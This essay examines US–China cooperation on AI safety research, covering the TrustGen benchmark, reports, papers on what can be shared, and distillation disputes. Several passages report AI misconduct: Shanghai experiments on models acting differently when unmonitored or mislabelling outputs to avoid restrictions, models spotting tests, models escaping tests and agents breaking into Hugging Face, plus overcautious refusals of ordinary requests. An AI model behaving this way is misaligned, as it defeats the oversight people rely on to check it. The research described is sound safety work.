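*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to models that produce images and models that read them. Its benchmark, TrustGen, is also meant to fix a weakness of TrustLLM. Once a fixed set of questions is public, developers can train on it, on purpose or by accident, and their models then score well without behaving any better. TrustGen collects new source material, writes test questions from it and rephrases them, so that each round differs from the last.

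Their score tables give results for 37 entries, ten of them from Chinese companies. The averages below are out of 100.

| Type of model | Tested | Chinese | Best Chinese average | Best other average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 8 | 3 | CogView-3-Plus, 75.0 | DALL-E 3, 72.5 |
| Language | 19 | 5 | QwQ-32B, 79.7 | o1-mini, 82.8 |
| Images and text | 10 | 2 | Qwen2-VL-72B, 63.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 75.5 |

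Huang and colleagues conclude that some open models now match or beat the best closed ones, a better result for open models than TrustLLM reported earlier. They report that the leading models now usually score within ten points of each other, and suggest that companies have been learning from one another. The tests may also have become too easy to tell good models apart. Some models are still too cautious and refuse ordinary requests.

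The five Chinese language models average 79.0 and the fourteen others 80.0, but this comparison is unreliable because the scores almost certainly contain a mistake. In 16 of the 19 rows, the fairness and privacy scores are identical to two decimal places, and both count toward the model's average. If a model's true privacy score were ten points lower, its average would fall by about 1.4 points, which is more than the gap between the two groups.

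The clearest difference is in the safety of models that read images. The two Chinese models, from Zhipu and Alibaba, scored 43 and 49 for safety, the lowest of the ten, while GPT-4o scored 97. Yet the same two came first and second on ethics. A company choosing a model would need to know which of these scores matters for its product, and it can't tell either score from the average. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the scores are of little use for judging the models people use now.

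About 25 of TrustGen's 66 authors, including Sun, also worked on TrustLLM. Yue Huang, Chujie Gao and Siyuan Wu, who were visiting students at Lehigh when they worked on TrustLLM, led TrustGen, and its two corresponding authors were at Notre Dame. The core group stayed together and grew, but it lost its already thin institutional tie to China. None of TrustGen's 34 listed institutions is in mainland China, and the two Microsoft researchers from Beijing are no longer among the authors.

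### Experiments on deception in Shanghai

The rough estimate of 900 joint US–China safety papers in a decade implies an average of about 90 a year, and many of those presumably report experiments. Nobody seems to keep a list of the experimental papers, and none from 2026 with authors at both a mainland Chinese and a Western institution seems to have become as widely cited as the survey or TrustLLM.

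Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, both Chinese organisations, published some of the best-documented safety experiments in China in their 2025 report on testing leading models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) builds on that report and summarises two of its tests for deceptive alignment.

The first test checks whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be unmonitored. The researchers put it in a simulated setting where becoming more capable conflicts with following safety rules. They then send it jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get around its safeguards, in a monitored "Eval" stage and an unmonitored "Deploy" stage. If a model refused 95 of 100 such requests in the first stage and only 70 in the second, the drop of 25 would suggest that it behaves well partly because of the monitoring. In the actual test, most models stayed under control,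 but some advanced reasoning models showed moderate signs of deception.

In the second test, models label AI outputs as safe or unsafe. Developers increasingly use models for this work because people can't read millions of answers. To avoid restrictions, a model could label harmful outputs as safe, so the researchers compared the share of outputs that models labeled safe in different settings. They found no clear sign that current models mislabel outputs for this reason.

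Both tests work only if the model believes what the researchers tell it about its situation. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use. A model that recognised the unmonitored stage as part of a test could behave well in both stages, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it was honest. The "moderate" deception could also be an ordinary failure of safeguards that the wording of the second stage made more likely.

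A foreign partner would be useful here because a second team could write its own scenarios and check whether the same models still look deceptive. A group in London could do this with open-weight Chinese models and the published method, without receiving anything confidential from Shanghai. The result would be a replication, and would become a joint paper only if the two groups planned the tests and wrote up the results together.

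### The International AI Safety Report

At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, world leaders asked for a shared scientific account of AI risks. An interim edition came out in 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Shorter updates came out between the two full reports, including *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which covers technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio chairs the project, and the British AI Security Institute and Mila provide its secretariat.

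China is one of the countries that nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts of the report. The 2026 report lists the countries, and the members' names are on its website. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, who helped start the International Dialogues, are two of the 24 senior advisers. Of the 33 writers other than Bengio, only Kwan Yee Ng works for a Chinese organisation.

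The United States is not on the published list of nominating countries, which may be incomplete. Americans still wrote much of the text, including people at Stanford, Harvard and MIT. On this evidence, the Chinese government has a formal role in the process that the American government may lack, contrary to the usual view of China as the outsider in international AI safety work.

None of the 18 companies that reviewed the draft is from mainland China. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as two South Korean firms, LG and Naver. If the draft had misdescribed how Alibaba tests its models, nobody at Alibaba would have had a formal chance to point out the error, though Ng, Yao and Zhang, who don't work there, might have noticed it.

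Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate", so no government or company can veto a passage. For example, the writers could keep a sentence about Chinese models even if China's nominee objected to it. There seems to be no public record of who asked for which changes, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

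The Singapore Consensus is supposed to record what its participants agree on, whereas the International AI Safety Report can include findings that some reviewers dislike. A finding's inclusion in the report therefore doesn't prove that China or anyone else accepts it. According to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of Bengio, any individual writer or the governments that supported it. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations.

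In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on dangers from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

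The summary of recent developments has little on Chinese practice. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025, but the summary doesn't name them, so it's unclear how many are Chinese. It describes most such measures as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists China, the European Union, the United States and Canada among the places that had started or finished regulating AI.

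In their notice of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Scott Singer and Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. Singer is one of the report's writers and Munga is a senior adviser, so they are not neutral, but the claim is plausible because more than 100 experts were involved. The report involves much less collaboration between Chinese and Western researchers than one might expect from that total.

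### How a joint paper comes about

People in the field often describe a typical joint paper this way. A doctoral student from Wuhan spends a year at a Western university and goes home with a half-finished idea for testing safeguards. She and her former host continue the work by email. They choose open-weight models, because both can run identical copies on their own machines, and public test questions, because neither needs permission to use them. If they want to include GPT or Claude, the Western partner runs those tests, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China.

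This arrangement avoids most of the legal trouble because it involves no secret weights to export and no users' conversations to send out of China. It also costs little. But the author lists support only parts of this account.

| Text | Authors or writers | At Chinese organisations | Led from | Visible link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment survey | 24 | 16 at Peking University, 2 at Concordia AI | Peking University | Concordia AI |
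| TrustLLM | About 70 | None, except 2 at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory | Lehigh and Notre Dame | Visiting students |
| TrustGen | 66 | None | Notre Dame | Co-authors from TrustLLM |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | 33 | 1 at Concordia AI | Britain and Canada | Nomination and invitation |

The joint papers and reports rely mainly on public data and published research. TrustLLM combined existing datasets with new ones, which its authors promised to release with their code. The survey and the International AI Safety Report draw mainly on published research. Open models are common but not essential, since both benchmarks also tested closed ones. Results from closed models are harder to repeat, because a company can change or withdraw its model, while a downloaded copy stays the same.

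TrustLLM is the clearest example of students linking institutions. Its five visiting students came to Lehigh from other Western institutions. Four of the five were major contributors, and three of them went on to lead the successor. Students would be expected to link Beijing and California in the same way, but TrustLLM is not proof that they do.

Concordia AI staff worked on both the survey and the International AI Safety Report, so an organisation that introduces people can also connect researchers, as a shared teacher does. Such links may be more common in safety research than elsewhere in machine learning, because few Chinese professors have specialised in safety for long enough to have former students abroad.

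These are also unusually large projects. A typical machine learning paper has perhaps five or six authors, and personal ties probably matter more in a group that small. WIRED's 141 joint papers from NeurIPS 2025 would be a better sample for testing the student link, because OpenReview asks authors to list their advisers and close collaborators. A researcher could check how many of those papers pair an author in China with a former supervisor or classmate in the United States, and whether the safety papers differ from the rest.

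## The dispute over which safety research can be shared

Joint papers so far rely mostly on public data and published methods, so a rival could learn most of what is in them from public sources. Closer cooperation would mean sharing tests, software or access to unreleased models. Some experts think parts of this are safe enough to start now. Others, including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, think it would be foolish to rely on any Chinese promise about AI.

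### Four risks of working with a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to separate safe projects from risky ones. It describes four risks.

A joint project might make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques, such as learning from human feedback, also improve performance. It might also help one side more than the other. For example, if an American company already has a training method as good as the one a joint team develops, only its Chinese competitor gains.

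The other two risks have less to do with AI progress. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak, and their foreign partners would learn this too. A partner could also use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software both sides will use.

Most rules limiting contact depend on who the partner is. Bucknall and colleagues point out that official guidance tells academics to check a partner's identity and military links but says little about which AI topics are dangerous. A professor can therefore follow every rule and still share something harmful, or drop a harmless project because of her partner's employer.

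### Ratings for four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues then judge four areas against these risks:

- **Verification** means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it.
- **Protocols** are written procedures and standards, including the safety frameworks that companies publish.
- **Infrastructure** is the shared computers and software that researchers use.
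- **Evaluations** are tests of what a model can and will do.

| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
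| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The paper concludes that verification and protocols are the best areas for cooperation between rivals, but it doesn't advise against the other two areas. It rates no area worse than moderate.

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh the benefits of cooperation, so the ratings don't show whether a moderate risk is worth taking. Two of the 22 authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues, and none works at a Chinese institution. Chinese authors might have rated some things differently, such as monitoring features in chips, which Chinese officials distrust.

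The four areas also leave out much of the field, including new methods for training models to behave well, which take up a large part of the Peking University survey. Judging by Bucknall and colleagues' example of learning from human feedback, these methods would probably score worse than protocols on the first two risks.

### An incident form and a pathogen test

Suppose researchers at Tsinghua and Oxford write a common definition of an AI incident and a form for reporting one. The form has fields for what the system did, whether anyone had told it to, who was harmed and what fixed the problem. Writing the form makes no model more capable and gives neither side new technical knowledge. But a completed form might contain secrets, so the researchers also have to agree which details to send to whom.

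The main danger is that a state or company will push for a definition that serves its own interests. Bucknall and colleagues note that both have used standards bodies this way, though they consider such misuse by China the exception. A company might argue for counting only harm done by released products, which would exclude the incidents of summer 2026 in which models broke out of tests.

Suppose the same researchers want to find out whether an unreleased American model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. They need specialists to write test questions, and a good set of questions and answers shows which steps are hard and how to get past them. They also need to get the model's best performance, because otherwise it would look safer than it is.

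Techniques for doing this are useful to any developer. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers have since added it to their models' standing instructions. Anyone who wanted a dangerous model could also use a reliable score as a target. And the Tsinghua team would need access to the American model and could misuse it.

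The researchers could reduce these risks if each side tested its own models and shared only a summary, or if they used a sealed test environment, which engineers have tried on a small scale. They could also study something less sensitive, such as how often models make biased or false statements. Such studies are also evaluations, so a single rating for evaluations covers projects with very different risks.

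### Sharing without trust

Matt Sheehan, who tracked Chinese researchers who published at NeurIPS 2019, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he expects each country to reduce AI risks out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and would treat a binding agreement as a bonus. He thinks contact between the two sides would help both build safer systems and show each what the other is doing, and that without this information, leaders will assume the other side has abandoned safety to win the race.

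Sheehan accepts that teaching someone to test for a dangerous ability can come close to teaching them to build it. He proposes sharing techniques that help safety much more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety in percentages like this, so the rule is hard to apply to borderline cases, but it gives sensible answers in clear ones. It would allow researchers to share a better way to catch a model hiding its mistakes, but not a way to train the same model on half the chips.

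Sheehan doesn't ask either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, their American counterparts can ask follow-up questions and soon find out whether anyone has thought about it. He wouldn't loosen chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, because he thinks a half-hearted concession wouldn't make anything safer.

Events so far fit Sheehan's approach fairly well. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, adopted risk thresholds like those of Western companies without any agreement between governments. But he also wants Americans to learn from China's system for registering and testing models, and there is little sign yet that they have.

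Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, wants more joint work. In his China Daily article *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) distinguishes failures that stay in one country from those that cross borders. A faulty self-driving car in Shenzhen is China's problem, but a model that helps people design biological weapons endangers everyone. For the second kind, he proposes shared records of incidents and vulnerabilities, followed by joint red-team exercises on advanced models.

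Castro says none of this requires trust. That is more convincing for incident records than for red-teaming, which has most of the problems of the pathogen test. Reporting vulnerabilities is somewhere in between, because a warning about a weakness helps the developer fix it, but a rival can also use it to attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

He cites work by American and Soviet scientists on nuclear safety as a precedent, though the best-known exchanges between their laboratories began after the Soviet Union collapsed. Bucknall and colleagues describe a closer parallel from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons, but few AI safety techniques are so easy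 to separate from the systems they protect.

Recent vulnerability discoveries are discouraging for Castro. China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. An American security firm found AI vulnerabilities in the Chinese messaging app WeChat, which caused concern in China. Both discoveries added to the distrust, and neither led to a joint investigation. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects much the same after a serious accident. According to a summary by the Trivium China Podcast, she thinks Beijing's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would shut others out rather than share what had happened.

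### "We can't verify"

According to AP's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Sacks argued on Fox News in September 2026 that the United States could not check whether China was keeping a promise on AI, unlike with Soviet nuclear weapons. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said.

Compliance would be hard to verify, which is a strong objection to an agreement to slow AI development. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running an online shop. Bucknall and colleagues say methods for checking how much computing power a developer has used are at an early stage. Mathematical proofs that a system will behave as specified don't yet work for language models.

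But Sacks's objection is also a reason to work on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the safer areas to share. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side learned little beyond what the other had agreed to show. Because a partner might still build a secret way to fake compliance into verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find flaws. Neither country is likely to trust tools that the other builds alone.

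Most research sharing doesn't depend on promises. A reader in California can rerun an experiment from Shanghai if the code is public. American laboratories can also download and test China's open-weight models, but Chinese researchers can't do the same with Claude or GPT, so released models are harder for the Chinese side to verify. Neither side can inspect the other's unreleased models.

Sacks's argument therefore matters most for proposals that would limit what each country builds. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes one such proposal from Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, for agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings objects that this treats talks about reducing risk as if they were arms control. The objection barely applies to Sheehan's plan, in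 which neither government promises the other anything.

### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of a larger, more capable one. Developers often do this with their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to do it with theirs. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that their models had been distilled without permission. Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

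In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the FBI and two other agencies published a joint advisory accusing six companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies also accused the companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

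China denied the accusation the next day, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said the country's progress came from its own efforts. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and distillation a neutral method that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. In July, Beijing had made a similar accusation against American companies, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

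The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't rebut the accusation that the companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service. Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The American agencies' claim about the Chinese government is even harder for outsiders to check.

The distillation accusations have made it harder to talk about safety. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues report in the Financial Times that an American Commerce Department official raised the issue with China's internet regulator at a meeting in Chengdu in July, and that Chinese officials rejected the complaint. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told the newspaper that the claims create security fears and political pressure that hinder cooperation. The reports mention no joint safety project that ended because of the accusations, so the known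 effect is on talks between experts and officials.

They could also interfere with research directly, because a safety test can look like distillation. Google complained in February about an attack of 100,000 queries. A safety team that asked a model 10,000 questions ten times each would send as many, including many attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A company that saw this traffic from an account linked to China would have good reason to block it. The team could avoid this by asking the company's permission first, but that is difficult in a country where the company doesn't offer its models.

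Joint safety papers do not seem to have been a route for this kind of copying. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers and kept that position in the data they used, yet there appears to be no publicly known case of a company's secrets leaking through such a paper. The known or alleged losses came through customer accounts, hacking and employees such as Linwei Ding. This is some evidence that joint papers are low-risk, though a leaked idea would be much harder to detect than a copied file.

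### Xiao Qian's case for contact

Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which is on the Pentagon's list of research partners it won't fund. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the main obstacles to cooperation are political, since experts already discuss many of the technical questions informally. Her May 2026 article, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, lists loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks among the subjects of those discussions.

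Xiao would start with the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, which she thinks offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. She also proposes a regular working group on testing and emergency contacts between agencies, so that neither side mistakes an AI failure for an attack. She criticises Beijing as well as Washington, writing that China has not publicly set out what it wants from the official dialogue.

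She adds that researchers need to be able to take part without fearing that it will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. That fear is reasonable, given how universities and employers already treat contact with China. But emergency contacts and expert talks are easier than joint research, and her agenda includes little that would have people from both countries work on the same experiment.

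Her best example of cooperation is an open model from Z.ai, which she writes helped contain the attack when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Z.ai had put the model online for anyone to use, so nobody needed to negotiate an agreement with the company, which is on the Entity List. This supports her claim that distrust need not prevent useful sharing, though it is stronger evidence for open release than for official dialogue.

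### Pacing and containment

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators placed inside companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global coordination. He also wants the United States to keep its lead over China. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Amodei acknowledges that this lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down.

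If American models were a year ahead, for example, American companies could delay by up to a year before Chinese ones caught up. Chip controls that lengthened the lead would leave more time for safety work. On this reasoning, the controls are a safety measure, and Amodei wants to keep them and stop distillation.

Many in China see this as confirming their suspicion that talk of safety is a way to contain their country. The foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering", and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, said one aim was "to blunt China's AI advance". Xiao, who wants cooperation, told the Financial Times that Chinese safety experts were disappointed because the essay made the room for cooperation look smaller than they had hoped.

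The suspicion is justified to the extent that Amodei openly wants China to stay behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not sign a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. By throttling he presumably means holding back China's AI progress. Such a threat might produce an agreement, but it would also make the suspicion of containment much harder to dispel.

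The suspicion is less convincing when applied to the whole safety movement. The first steps of Amodei's plan would restrict American companies, and Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, so Washington was hardly using it against China. China's national standards body and internet regulator also say that AI may escape human control, and in September the minister of state security published an essay on the dangers of AI, though he aimed part of it at American companies.

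Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown. Executives and investors told Olcott and colleagues that leading Chinese AI groups did not seriously discuss catastrophic risks internally. A person familiar with the regulators' thinking told them that strict controls would not serve China while it was still catching up.

A joint safety paper doesn't stop anyone from buying chips or training a model, so the charge of trying to contain China applies much better to proposals for slowing AI development and controlling chips than to research. Still, research can be hard to separate from restrictions. Under the import rule that scientists proposed at the 2024 Beijing dialogue, for example, a test they developed together could later be used to decide whether a Chinese model may be sold abroad.

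Participants in the informal talks before the September summit thought the two countries might agree on shared systems for evaluating models, ways to disclose malicious uses, and early warnings when an advanced system behaves unexpectedly. One participant sent the Trump administration a proposal, which seemed to be making no progress before Xi's visit. The incident channel that Washington announced after the visit could carry the warnings, but it would not by itself give the two countries a shared way to test models.
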